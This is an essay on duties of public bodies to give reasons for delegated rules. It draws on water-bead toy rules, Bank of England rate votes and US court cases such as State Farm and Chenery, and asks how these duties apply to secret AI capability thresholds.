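# Reason-giving duties for bodies that set rules under delegated power, and how they apply to AI capability thresholds

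## What a duty to give reasons requires

A duty to give reasons requires a public body to publish why it decided as it did. It matters most for unelected bodies, such as regulators and central banks. Legislatures give these bodies power to set rules, and in return often require them to publish their rationale, their evidence and sometimes the disagreements among those who voted. Two ordinary recent decisions show what this looks like.

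On 5 November 2026 the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, raised its main interest rate to 4%. Its rate-setting committee published its 8–1 vote and its reasons the same day in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). Inflation was 3.5% in September, and the committee thought it would probably reach about 5% by mid-2027, mostly because of energy prices. The committee conceded that it had little evidence so far of those prices spreading into wages and other goods, but it raised the rate because it judged that enough inflationary pressure was already on its way. One member wanted 4.25%, and EconoTimes named her as Catherine L Mann in *Bank of England Raises Rate to 4% in 8-1 Vote* (2026).

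The other decision concerns water beads, absorbent polymer pellets that swell in liquid and are sold as toys. A child who swallows one can end up with a blocked intestine. In December 2025 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) published a rule requiring every bead in a toy to pass through a 5.0 mm hole when fully swollen. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Toys* (2025), which contains the rule and its explanation, begins with the estimated 6,300 injuries that US emergency departments treated between 2017 and 2022. The existing standard used a 20 mm hole because its drafters thought blockages happened at the outlet of the stomach. Incident reports showed that beads were passing that point, swelling, and getting stuck where the small intestine meets the large. The commission first proposed 9.0 mm. It received 135 public comments, answered the significant points one by one, and reduced the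 limit to 5.0 mm. When the rule took effect, the CPSC announced that beads that fail the standard are now illegal to sell in the United States.

### Delegated power and the question of legitimacy

Both bodies were engaged in delegated rule-setting, which means making binding or influential rules under power given to them by a legislature. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, December 2025* (2025) says that the Bank of England Act 1998 gives the Bank "operational responsibility" for meeting the Government's inflation target. Ministers choose the target, currently 2%, and the committee chooses the interest rate that it thinks will meet it. The American toy statute is looser. It requires the commission to provide the highest feasible level of safety and leaves the commission to work out what that means in millimetres.

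Legislatures delegate partly because they lack the time and knowledge to settle every detail, such as the gauge size for each toy. Max Weber, the German sociologist who gave the classic account of bureaucracy, described officials chosen for their credentials, working full time within a defined jurisdiction and for defined purposes. Rubin (2003), in *It's Time to Make the Administrative Procedure Act Administrative*, treats that description as the basic fact about modern government. Delegating interest rates also makes a promise of stable prices easier to believe, because a government facing an election has reason to want cheap borrowing now and to leave the inflation to its successor. Another, less flattering explanation is that legislators delegate hard choices to avoid the blame for them.

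Delegated power can be very wide. *Reasoned Administration* (Mashaw, 2007) describes the American statutes of the late 1960s and early 1970s on car safety, workplace safety and the environment as almost empty of substantive requirements. These statutes left federal officials to write the rules for nearly every industry.

A limit of 5.0 mm rather than 12 mm takes products off the shelves to lower the risk to children, and somebody has to decide that the trade-off is worth making. A higher interest rate makes mortgages more expensive for some people and protects the savings of others. These choices raise a question of legitimacy because they put some people's interests ahead of others', and voters cannot remove the people who made them.

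"Legitimate" has two meanings that are easily confused. A body has normative legitimacy if it has a right to decide, whether or not people accept the decision. It has perceived legitimacy if the people it governs accept it, which surveys and experiments can measure. The two can differ, for example when a popular agency exceeds its powers or a distrusted one acts within them.

Arguments for reason-giving sometimes appeal to one meaning of legitimacy and sometimes to the other. In 2004 an English judge, Jeremy Sullivan, explained why planning authorities had become obliged to give reasons for granting permission. He said that encouraging the public to take part and then not telling them why they had lost had become a "justifiable source of grievance, which undermined confidence in the planning system". His claim about confidence concerns perceived legitimacy and could be tested empirically.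 Mashaw appeals to the other meaning, and makes a claim that no survey could disprove, when he writes that to live under authority that offers no reasons is to be treated as "a mere object of the law".

### What a body must publish, for whom, and when

A reason-giving duty can have four different objects.

The rationale is the reasoning that leads from the power and the facts to the decision. For water beads, the rationale for a 5.0 mm limit is roughly that the statute requires the highest feasible safety, so the limit should be below the measurements commenters had cited, with some margin. They had cited a girl whose ear canal measured 5.9 mm and a study that put the average airway of a baby under one at 6 mm at the cricoid cartilage.

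The evidence is what the rationale relies on, here the ear-canal case, the airway study and the injury data. Readers who have only the rationale can follow the argument but cannot check it.

Answering objections is a separate requirement and takes more work. Two makers of water-bead guns supported a limit of 12 mm. The commission replied that a 13 mm bead had blocked the intestine of a 13-month-old girl, though that case doesn't show that a 12 mm bead is dangerous. Paediatricians' and surgeons' groups wanted a limit of 2 or 3 mm, and the commission rejected those limits too because the groups had supplied no data for them. Objectors may find such replies unconvincing, but they can at least see the reasoning and challenge it.

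Dissent, the last of the four, is disagreement within the body. The water-bead rule passed 2–0, so there was no dissent to publish. The Bank's committee was divided, and the public could learn that one of its nine members thought the rise too small. Some central banks name the dissenters in the announcement itself. The Federal Reserve (2026), for example, listed the three members who voted against its July decision and what they preferred.

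Neither body did all four. The Bank does not invite comment on a proposed interest rate, so it has no objections to answer. Saying that an agency "gives reasons" is therefore not very informative without specifying which of the four it publishes.

What counts as a good reason depends on the audience. In Mashaw's scheme, officials explain themselves upwards to superiors, legislatures and courts, sideways to other agencies, and downwards to the firms and people they govern. "My supervisor told me to" may satisfy the head of a bureau, but it will not satisfy a parliamentary committee or a judge. A regulated company mainly needs to know what to do and whether a challenge is worth the money. Courts need enough to judge whether the decision was lawful, and a legislature wants to know whether the body is doing the job it was given. The wider public may only want to know whether anyone thought the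 matter through. One document rarely serves all of them. In addition to the full water-bead rule, CPSC has a short web page for manufacturers, *Water Bead Toys Business Guidance*, which gives the size limit, the chemical limit and the warning labels. It has no injury data or replies to critics, which a factory manager would have little use for.

The timing of reasons matters partly because a reason written for a lawsuit may not be the one officials acted on. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the US Secretary of Transportation had settled the location of an interstate highway without stating why, and officials gave sworn explanations once opponents sued. The Supreme Court refused to rely on them, calling them "merely 'post hoc' rationalizations", that is, after-the-fact justifications. European law has sometimes allowed reasons to be given later. In 1987 the European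 Court of Justice held that a national authority refusing a worker a right of free movement could give its reasons in the decision itself or later, if the worker asked.

The other reason is that critics can correct a rule before it is final. The CPSC published its proposal in September 2024, fifteen months before the final rule, and explained how it had arrived at a limit of 9.0 mm. A three-year-old had swallowed about 1,200 beads and passed them all. The commission bought samples of the same product, found that they swelled to between 9.32 and 15.20 mm, and set its limit just under the smallest. Critics could then challenge that specific reasoning. The Toy Association, a trade body, objected that the smallest bead in another batch could have been 10 or 11 mm. Safety advocates responded that a 9 mm bead does damage in the ears and airways, however easily it passes through the gut, and it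 was their evidence that led the commission to change the limit. If the commission had revealed its basis only with the final rule, that evidence would have come too late.

### Three legal starting points

In the United States, an agency's duty to give reasons for a general rule comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), not the Constitution. The agency must give notice of its proposal, take comments, and include in the final rule "a concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. This phrase had little effect for about twenty years, until broad safety statutes and a wave of lawsuits arrived. In 1968 Judge Carl McGowan of the federal appeals court in Washington warned against an "overly literal reading" of it. He wrote that judges had to be able to see which major policy issues had come up and why the agency had reacted as it did. Courts now routinely send rules back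 for poor explanation, under the test known as arbitrary-and-capricious review. Agencies' explanations can now be far from concise, and the water-bead explanation fills more than a dozen dense pages of the government's official journal.

In the European Union, the duty comes from Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which Mashaw quotes in a slightly different earlier version, Article 253 of the EC Treaty. Legal acts must "state the reasons on which they are based" and refer to any proposals or opinions that the treaties required the institutions to obtain. This covers general rules as well as individual decisions. Mashaw stresses that it applies even to general acts that nobody has a right to challenge in court, since a duty that existed only to help judges would not cover them. The two systems are close on how much a body must write. Neither requires it to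 discuss every point raised, but it must show how it resolved the main ones.

English common law starts from the opposite end. The House of Lords stated the orthodox position in *Doody*, a 1993 case: there is no general duty to give reasons. Public Law for Everyone's *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017) describes how later judges worked out exceptions, and HSF Kramer's *Public bodies reasoning must leave no room for genuine doubt* (2018) summarises the result: no general duty in any context, though fairness may require reasons in some circumstances. Anyone who wants reasons must therefore find a statute or make an argument about fairness. (The Bank of England publishes its votes because Parliament wrote that duty into the 1998 Act.)

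Statutes are inconsistent about when they require reasons. In the UK Supreme Court's *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), Lord Carnwath reviewed the planning statutes and found it hard to detect a coherent approach. A council that refused planning permission had to state its full reasons, but until 2003 a council that granted it had no statutory duty to give any.

In that case, a developer wanted to build 521 homes in a protected valley outside Dover. The council's officers wrote a report of about 135 pages recommending no more than 365. After an evening's debate, the planning committee approved all 521. The permission ran to more than 50 pages and included 183 conditions, but no formal statement of reasons. The Court of Appeal quashed the permission, and the Supreme Court agreed.

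There is still no agreement on what the general principle should be. Lord Carnwath rested the common-law duty mainly on the courts' need to supervise public bodies. In UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, the legal scholar Paul Daly points out that nearly every public decision is open to judicial review, so this rationale would seem to produce a general duty, which English law does not recognise. The article *Reason-giving in administrative law* describes the English legal literature as full of arguments for such a duty.

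### Capability thresholds and what can be secret

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI model becomes subject to extra duties or limits. For example, a government might require a developer to notify it before releasing any model that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. Such a threshold serves the same purpose as the 5.0 mm gauge, and whoever sets it faces the same questions about why they chose that level and not another.

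The evidence is different, though. A full record of a model breaking into a network may double as instructions for doing it, whereas a study of ear canals doesn't help anyone hurt a child. Hazardous evidence is information that could help someone cause harm if published, whether or not a government has restricted it. Classified evidence is information that a government restricts by law on national security grounds. It may be harmless in itself, such as the name of the agency that ran a test. Commercially confidential evidence belongs to a company and would help its competitors, as details of how it trained a model might. The same test result can be all three, but the distinction matters because a government can declassify a document and a company can waive confidentiality, while a working attack is dangerous to publish no matter who consents.

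The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people access to their own files subject to "the legitimate interests of confidentiality and of professional and business secrecy". The next line, on the obligation to give reasons, contains no such exception, so a body may have to withhold a document and still have to explain its decision.

It also helps to ask what exactly is secret. Suppose the CPSC had wanted to hide something about water beads.

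- **The rule.** The commission could have told nobody that the limit was 5.0 mm. Manufacturers would then learn the standard only privately, or by failing it.
- **The reasons.** It could have published the limit without the argument. Companies could comply, but neither they nor a court could tell whether the commission had considered the right things.
- **The evidence.** It could have published the limit and the argument while withholding the injury reports and medical studies. Outsiders could follow the logic and would have to take the facts on trust.
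- **The application.** It could have published all of that and kept quiet about which products had failed. Nobody outside could then see whether it treated similar products alike.

A body can publish a rule but leave out the evidence or the reasons for it. In Dover, the permission was public and so was most of the evidence, in the officers' long report, but the reasons were missing. A safety agency with hazardous test results might be able to publish its rule and most of its reasoning but not the results. The threshold that the United States set up in 2026 under Executive Order 14409 is itself classified.

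Secrecy of any of these kinds is especially awkward for American law because it relies on private parties to check agencies. Rubin complains that every basic provision of the APA depends on this one method of control. Publication informs private parties, the comment period lets them respond, and judicial review lets them sue. He thought this was a poor design even for ordinary regulation. It worked rather well for water beads, but only because a safety campaigner could read the commission's argument for 9.0 mm and submit a paper about an ear.

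## Why giving reasons might make delegated power legitimate

The campaigner's paper about the ear improved the rule, and that is a good reason to make agencies explain themselves. But the improvement doesn't show that the commission had any right to make the rule. The commissioners might also have reached 5.0 mm by guessing, without giving reasons, which leaves the question of what would have been wrong with that.

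American lawyers tend to defend reason-giving by listing its benefits. A recent example is *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving* (Kochan, 2026), which traces the habit of explaining official acts to 1776, when the signers wrote that "a decent respect to the opinions of mankind" required them to state their causes. Kochan argues that reasons let people check whether an official treats them equally and leave a record to hold the official to. He also argues that giving reasons makes officials deliberate more carefully and builds trust, which makes people more willing to obey. Some of these claims concern what officials owe people, and others predict how people will behave. Kochan supports the predictions by citing other legal scholars, not measurements.

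He also concedes that in the United States, legislatures, courts and juries have no general legal duty to explain their decisions, and for the most part neither does the President. If exercising power without giving reasons were always illegitimate, most statutes and every jury's guilty verdict would be illegitimate. Anyone who thinks that regulators in particular must explain themselves therefore needs to show why they have a duty that these others do not.

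### Respect for persons

Mashaw makes the boldest claim, that people have a fundamental right to reasons. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Human beings act on reasons and can evaluate the reasons that others give them.
2. Officials who coerce people without giving reasons ignore that capacity and use those people as mere means to the state's purposes.
3. A democracy treats each individual as an end, so its officials may not use people in this way.
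4. Officials who coerce people therefore owe them reasons, whether or not the reasons do any further good.

The first premise comes from the philosopher John Gardner, who holds that we can't help wanting what we did to have been supported by adequate reasons, because otherwise our lives make no sense to us. The third premise comes from Kant.

The words "whether or not" separate Mashaw from the American courts, which mostly treat reasons as a means to an end. When the Supreme Court decides what procedures the Constitution guarantees to an individual, it weighs the private interest at stake, the chance that an extra safeguard would prevent a mistake, and the burden on the government. Under this test, nobody has a constitutional right to an explanation that wouldn't prevent mistakes. Mashaw thinks this approach protects the wrong people. Someone who already has a legal entitlement gets reasons,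 while someone who asks an agency to enforce a rule against a company that is harming her generally can't find out why the agency refused. In response to the objection that explaining everything would be too burdensome, he quotes Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote in a 1972 dissent that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist".

Juries are a problem for the second premise. A jury convicts without explanation, but a defendant who had a lawyer, heard the evidence and answered it has hardly been treated as a mere object. Voters can remove legislators who pass bad statutes. So a state can apparently respect people in ways other than giving reasons. Mashaw replies that administrators lack these other ways. Their connection to elections is thin, because people don't vote on details such as the gauge size for toys. As Weber observed, officials instead promise to decide on the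 basis of knowledge, and only their explanations can show that they kept that promise. This seems right about bodies like the Consumer Product Safety Commission. It also narrows the argument, which now depends on these bodies having little to offer besides reasons.

### Reasons that other people could accept

Staszewski (2009), in *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, doubts that elections make officials answer to voters for their decisions. Judges and scholars often assume that they do, and conclude that unelected officials should defer to elected ones. In one well-known survey, fewer than 20% of respondents could identify a single vote their House representative had cast over the previous two years. A voter who dislikes one policy may also like the candidate's other policies, and a President in a second term cannot run for re-election.

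Staszewski starts from the premise that a policy is legitimate only if officials have to answer for it. Elections make them answer only in a general way. A duty to explain makes them answer for particular policies, provided that the reasons are ones that free and equal citizens with different interests could reasonably accept. He concludes that giving such reasons can make an individual decision legitimate, whether the officials who made it are elected or unelected.

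The proviso rules out a reason like "The manufacturers are our friends" but allows "A bead of this size could block a child's intestine," even if a toy company would prefer a looser limit. The company doesn't have to agree, and Staszewski says an explanation can make a decision more legitimate without making it more popular. The test may also change what officials propose, since they tend to drop an option early if nobody can defend it in public. The political theorist Jon Elster, whose work Staszewski draws on, adds that to sound credible, speakers have to give up a little of what they want, because a perfect match between their interest and the public good looks suspicious.

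Critics object that nobody punishes an official for bad reasons. Staszewski answers that other people can criticise the decision, challenge it in court or campaign to reverse it, and that having to write reasons also disciplines the writer. Another objection is that the people who read official explanations are mostly organised and well off. Staszewski partly concedes this, but thinks the system can work even if most voters know nothing about it, as long as people with sufficiently diverse perspectives inform and contest the decision. The water-bead rule probably met that standard, because toy makers, doctors and safety campaigners all argued about it. A rule in a field with five companies and a handful of independent experts might not meet it.

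### Explanations that citizens can use as a check

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) is about the computer systems that governments and companies use to govern people, for example by allocating welfare or removing social media posts, but its argument applies to governing power in general. Lazar separates the question of what power is used for from the questions of how it is used and who has the right to use it. A wise and benign dictator may use power for good ends, but that doesn't settle whether the dictator uses it in the right way or has the right to use it.

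1. Governing power is legitimate only if officials stay within set limits and follow fair procedures, and only if the community has authorised them to govern.
2. A community can't enforce those limits, or knowingly give and withdraw its authorisation, unless its members are able to find out whether officials are meeting these conditions.
3. Members can find this out only if officials can explain how and why they decide.
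4. Officials who govern therefore owe the community explanations.

Lazar defends the second premise with an example. A town decides to appoint 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up rubbish you didn't drop, and he has no way to prove that he is a constable. Lazar thinks the town tried to give him authority over you and failed because it acted in secret.

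This duty is less demanding than it sounds. Officials owe it mainly to the whole political community rather than to the person affected by a decision. They must be able to explain if asked, but need not explain everything, and they can often explain a system of decisions instead of each one. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. A class action revealed that the system was averaging people's incomes, a rule that, in Lazar's words, it had "no business applying". People needed to know this rule, but not the computer code, to see what was wrong.

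Most patients would take a drug that works better over one that doctors understand better, and Lazar accepts that accuracy matters more than explanation in this case. But trials can measure whether a drug works, patients have good grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the same outcome. He thinks the argument doesn't extend to cases where those conditions fail. By this standard, a central bank could perhaps explain less than most bodies, since everyone can see from inflation figures whether it is hitting its target. A rule meant to prevent a rare disaster is much harder for the public to judge, because if no disaster happens, the rule may have worked or it may have been unnecessary.

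### A more modest standard

In *Minimally Democratic Administrative Law*, Mathews thinks theories like Staszewski's expect too much of institutions. He starts from the ideas of the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought the "common good" and the "will of the people" were illusions, and the political theorist Ian Shapiro, who sees democracy as a way to limit domination. Domination here means abusing power over people by disregarding their basic interests, such as security, health and education.

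An agency then doesn't have to show that its policy is the best available. A reasonable explanation is usually enough, and it can be political, such as that the policy fits the President's agenda. Officials owe a fuller justification when a decision threatens serious harm to someone's basic interests. Mathews accepts, for example, the fairly thin reasons that the US broadcasting regulator gave for penalising isolated swear words on television. He is more critical of a 1970s workplace asbestos standard that gave employers four years to comply. On health risk, a court accepted that the delay was "not irrational" because some industries needed the time, though it faulted the delay on other grounds. Mathews thinks the workers were entitled to a better reason than some industries' need for time.

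He applies the same test when officials do nothing. The US workplace safety regulator left its limit for hexavalent chromium, an industrial chemical that causes cancer, unchanged for more than thirty years. Its own study indicated that daily exposure at that limit over a working life would cause 88 to 342 extra cancer deaths per 1,000 workers. Leaving a limit alone can hurt people as much as changing it, so regulators should have to explain inaction too.

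This standard is modest in most cases but demanding for capability thresholds. A threshold set too low costs a developer money and delays its products, while one set too high could expose many people to attacks on hospitals or power supplies. Even a minimalist should therefore want serious reasons for the choice of threshold, mainly for the sake of the people it is meant to protect.

Mathews also points out that democracy isn't the only source of legitimate power. Courts get their legitimacy largely from impartiality and fair procedure, and expertise can partly legitimize highly technical decisions. This helps with the problem of juries, but it doesn't help regulators much when they make broad policy choices, which is where he thinks democratic legitimacy is needed most.

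### Four objections

Officials' stated reasons may not be their real ones. Mathews complains of a "tiresome charade" in which agencies pretend that their public reasons moved them and courts pretend to believe it. Staszewski replies that readers can test a reason without knowing whether the author believes it, and that insincere reasons are easier to find fault with. Lazar replies that an institution's explanation consists mostly of facts people can check without knowing officials' motives, such as what procedure officials followed, what evidence they used and whether they treated similar cases alike. Both replies are good defences of reasons as a check on power, but they support Mashaw's argument less, because an official who gives people a cover story isn't treating them as rational agents.

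Another objection is that reasons tie officials' hands. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made this point in *Giving Reasons* (1995), which both Staszewski and Kochan use. A reason is normally more general than the decision it supports, so whoever gives it takes on what Schauer calls "a prima facie commitment" to decide later cases the same way. The toy commission, for instance, turned down the doctors' stricter limits for lack of data. If that was its reason, it will have to think again when somebody supplies some. A regulator in a fast-moving field may not want to bind itself like this. But the commitment is only prima facie, and officials can depart from it if they explain what is different about the new case. Staszewski counts this as an advantage, since it pushes officials to treat people in similar positions alike. The real cost may be that officials protect themselves by writing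 reasons too vague to commit them to anything. (Reasons can also run out before the decision does, as when officials have to pick an exact number.)

Most people can't evaluate a central bank's inflation forecast, so it's not obvious what they gain from its publication. Lazar's standard is that a "reasonably competent" citizen should be able to tell whether officials had authority and used it properly, without having to follow every technical detail. That seems sensible for judging procedure, but it works less well for judging whether the evidence supports the decision, because most competent citizens can do that only by listening to other experts. Publishing technical reasons to everyone is useful largely because it lets experts who disagree examine them.

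Finally, a body can explain a decision well and still have no right to make it. If the Bank of England published a strong case for a 3% inflation target and then started aiming for it, it would be exceeding its power, because ministers set the target. Lazar accounts for this by making authorisation a separate requirement. Mashaw likewise says that an official decision depends on both the reasons for it and the statute that permits it.

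### What experiments have found

There is also a practical argument for requiring reasons. People who expect to justify a decision think harder about it, harder thinking leads to better decisions, and a body that decides well has a better claim to its power. The last step is doubtful, because competence alone doesn't give anyone the right to rule. Psychologists have tested the first two steps.

"Accountability" here means the expectation that someone may ask you to justify what you think or do. The penalty for a poor justification can be as mild as a contemptuous glance. In an experiment that the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 1983, people read evidence from a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first, but those who knew beforehand that they would have to justify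 it did not. Telling people only after they had read the evidence didn't prevent the error. This fits the courts' suspicion of after-the-fact justifications, though for a different reason, which is that people may have already made the mistake by the time they are asked for reasons.

Accountability can also make judgment worse. Tetlock and Richard Boettger found in 1989 that people who expected to explain their predictions paid more attention to irrelevant information, apparently because they were trying to use everything they had. Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that only some kinds of accountability produce careful, self-critical thinking. Such thinking is most likely when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also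 be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about how people decided than about which answer they gave. People who know what the audience thinks tend to drift towards its view, and those who have already committed themselves mostly look for ways to defend what they said.

These were largely laboratory studies of individuals, so their results may not apply to a regulator, which has lawyers, a budget and a minister. Still, they support a narrower claim than Kochan's about deliberative discipline. A duty to explain probably helps if officials know about it from the start and can't just tell a known audience what it wants to hear.

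Whether explanations make people accept decisions is a separate question, about perceived legitimacy. Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues studied it in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014) by having people read short invented accounts of representatives making a decision in a school, which revealed different amounts about the process. Readers accepted the procedure more readily when there was some transparency, but full openness wasn't necessary. Decision-makers who met behind closed doors could also gain acceptance by carefully justifying the result afterward. Opening up the whole process did better than this only when the discussion described came close to an ideal of reasoned deliberation.

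That is encouraging for a body that has to keep its discussions private. But a decision about a school is different from one about mass harm, and de Fine Licht's earlier work on how health services set priorities found signs that openness can reduce trust, perhaps because people dislike watching officials weigh lives against money. Acceptance is also weak evidence that a body has the right to decide, because people can accept a persuasive explanation of a bad decision.

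### Whether everyone must see the reasons

Giving reasons helps make power legitimate but isn't enough on its own, as the Bank's inflation target shows. It also isn't necessary for every kind of power, since jury verdicts are legitimate without reasons. But it is nearly necessary for unelected bodies with wide discretion over policy. Voters can't remove these bodies' members, their decisions are too political for expertise alone to justify, and they rarely give everyone affected anything like a trial.

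These arguments have different implications for secrecy. Mashaw's is the hardest to satisfy in private. If officials owe me reasons because I am a rational person whom they are coercing, they can't meet that duty by explaining themselves to someone else. He would extend this duty to people who depend on a rule for protection as well as to the companies that must obey it. It may be enough to give them the rationale and withhold some of the evidence, since they could still consider the argument and reject it, which they couldn't do if the whole rationale were secret.

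Staszewski says that reasons must ordinarily be public, and his argument depends on people with opposing interests being able to challenge them. A private hearing could partly meet this need if it included genuine opponents, but a briefing for a few like-minded officials could not. Keeping reasons private would also weaken the promise of consistency in later cases, because only the people present would know what the body had committed itself to.

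The practical argument requires the least publicity. If Lerner and Tetlock are right, a small panel of informed outsiders might improve officials' thinking as much as publication would, perhaps more. Officials would have to know from the start that the panel would question them, and the panel's preferences would have to stay hard to predict. Keeping them hard to predict would be difficult after the same reviewers had asked the same questions for a few years.

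Lazar argues that the need for secrecy doesn't weaken the duty to explain decisions. In his example, a military that uses AI against its adversaries shouldn't explain its decisions to them, but it should explain them in a secure setting to representatives of the people it protects. The public must have entrusted those representatives with the job. An expert whom the agency picked for itself would be a weaker substitute, even if she understood the evidence better.

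Legislators can hear the reasons and evidence for a rule in private on the public's behalf, but Lazar's own theory requires some things to be disclosed. His litter constables failed because nobody could confirm who had appointed them, so the public must at least know which body is deciding and where it got the power. He also says that legitimate power follows rules known in advance to the people subject to them, and a company has to know a rule to follow it.

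## How courts test the reasons behind a rule

Courts are the main enforcers of the duty to give reasons in the United States. People harmed by a rule can usually sue the agency that made it. If the judges find the agency's explanation inadequate, they can cancel the rule, even when Congress clearly gave the agency power to make it.

### From proposal to lawsuit

A judge can find fault at several stages, starting with the proposal. *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026) explains that a proposal must adequately foreshadow the final rule. The toy commission's change to its water-bead limit probably meets this test, because readers of the proposal knew that the size was open to argument. A final rule about magnets would have surprised them. Courts also expect the agency to disclose the data it relied on and to answer serious criticism when it publishes the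 final rule.

When somebody sues, the court first decides whether it can hear the case. The agency's action must be final. Under the usual test, as *The Brave New World of Administrative Law* (Wildermuth, 2026) describes it, the agency must have finished deciding, and its decision must have legal consequences. Much informal guidance fails this test, although companies may feel they have little choice but to follow it. The challenger must also sue in time, normally within six years. Since *Corner Post* (2024), that period starts when the rule injures the challenger, so a new company can challenge an old rule.

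Next, the judge asks whether the statute permits the rule. Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under the *Chevron* doctrine. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. But many statutes, like the one on toys, deliberately leave a choice to the agency. The judge then examines the agency's reasons to decide whether its choice was "arbitrary" or "capricious". Wildermuth expects this test to decide many disputes that judges would once have settled under *Chevron*. Bolinder (2026) argues that judges applying the test must be highly deferential to the agency.

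The judge normally considers only the administrative record, which is the evidence and submissions the agency had when it decided. If the agency's explanation is inadequate, the court sends the rule back and often cancels it in the meantime. The agency can adopt the same rule again if it explains it properly.

Courts used to apply the "arbitrary" test much more leniently. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld Oregon's standards for fruit and vegetable containers although the regulator had given no specific reasons for them. The justices supplied some themselves, such as the need to protect tender berries. In the 1960s and 1970s, Judge McGowan's court in Washington developed a stricter approach it called "hard look" review, partly because its judges feared that agencies had become too close to the industries they regulated. The Supreme Court adopted a version of it in a case about seat belts.

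### The seat-belt case

The Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co* (1983) concerned Standard 208, a rule that officials had by then imposed, amended, withdrawn and reimposed in about 60 notices. It began in 1967 as a requirement to install seat belts. Too few people wore them, so regulators turned to "passive restraints", which work without any action by the passenger. These were either airbags or automatic belts, which were attached to the door and closed around the passenger. In 1977 the Secretary of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in one or the other. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which ran the programme, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

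In 1981, under a new president and with the car industry in trouble, NHTSA withdrew the requirement. It had expected 60% of new cars to have airbags, but carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them. Most of those belts would be easy to detach and leave detached. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer predict much increase in belt use, and that carmakers and buyers shouldn't have to spend about $1 billion on such an uncertain benefit. Insurance companies, including State Farm, sued.

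The Court said that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It then listed four ways in which an explanation normally fails:

1. The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
2. It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
3. Its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it.
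4. Its explanation is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

NHTSA failed in the second way. It argued that the rule should be rescinded because people would detach the belts and the rule would do little good. But the rule also allowed airbags, which NHTSA still believed worked. If detachable belts were the problem, the obvious answer was to stop accepting them and require airbags. NHTSA could have rejected that option for good reasons, but its explanation didn't discuss it at all.

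All nine justices agreed on this point. They could see the gap in NHTSA's reasoning without knowing anything about car crashes, because the agency's own findings pointed to an option it had ignored. The Court added that an agency doesn't have to discuss every conceivable alternative, but NHTSA had to consider airbags because they were already one of the two ways to comply with the existing rule.

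The justices split 5–4 over the belts. Surveys had found that people with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as people with ordinary ones. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the surveyed cars wouldn't start with the belt undone and their buyers weren't typical. The majority accepted that as a matter for experts. But it thought NHTSA had overlooked people's inertia, because an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it, while a driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters, found NHTSA's explanation adequate. He added that an election is "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise the costs and benefits of its rules. On the belts, the majority came closer to second-guessing a prediction, which is the usual complaint about hard-look review.

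The Court told NHTSA to reconsider its decision but did not order anyone to install airbags. In this case at least, the duty to explain changed the result. According to the Department of Justice, the Secretary of Transportation adopted a new passive-restraint requirement after the ruling, phased in over four years from September 1986.

### Reasons that come too late

The carmakers' lawyers offered the Supreme Court reasons for rejecting an airbag-only rule, including that airbags might not suit small cars and that the public might dislike them. The Court refused to consider these arguments because NHTSA had not made them itself.

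Under the *Chenery* principle, a court judges an agency's decision only by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. Congress entrusted the choice to the agency, and a judge who supplied a missing reason would be making that choice instead. The principle is named after two Supreme Court decisions about the Securities and Exchange Commission. Managers of a company had bought its shares while the commission was supervising its reorganisation, and the commission refused to let them profit, saying that principles laid down by judges required it to refuse. In 1943 the Court found that those principles did not, and it declined to uphold the order on grounds the commission had not given. The commission then reached the same result by relying on its own experience with the statute, and the Court upheld the new order in 1947.

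*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) applied the principle to the ending of DACA, which affected about 700,000 people. The programme gave many immigrants who had arrived as children protection from deportation and eligibility for work permits and some other benefits. In 2017 the acting secretary, Elaine Duke, ended it because the Attorney General had concluded that it was unlawful. After a court found that explanation too thin, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memo with further reasons, including policy reasons that Duke hadn't given.

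The Supreme Court refused, by 5–4, to consider Nielsen's new reasons. The department could elaborate on Duke's original reasons or make a new decision with new reasons, but Nielsen had chosen to defend the old decision. The Court then rejected Duke's memo on much the same grounds as NHTSA's explanation. The legal objection was mainly to the benefits, and Duke hadn't considered ending those while keeping the protection from deportation. She also hadn't considered how people had built their lives around the programme.

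Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the ban on late reasons should apply to lawyers' arguments in court, not to a formal memo from the head of the department. His point has some merit, since Nielsen plainly had the authority to decide. Making officials start again can also look wasteful when everyone knows what they want, but they may run out of time to finish. The department hadn't completed a new termination when the presidency changed hands in January 2021.

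### Reasons that are not the real ones

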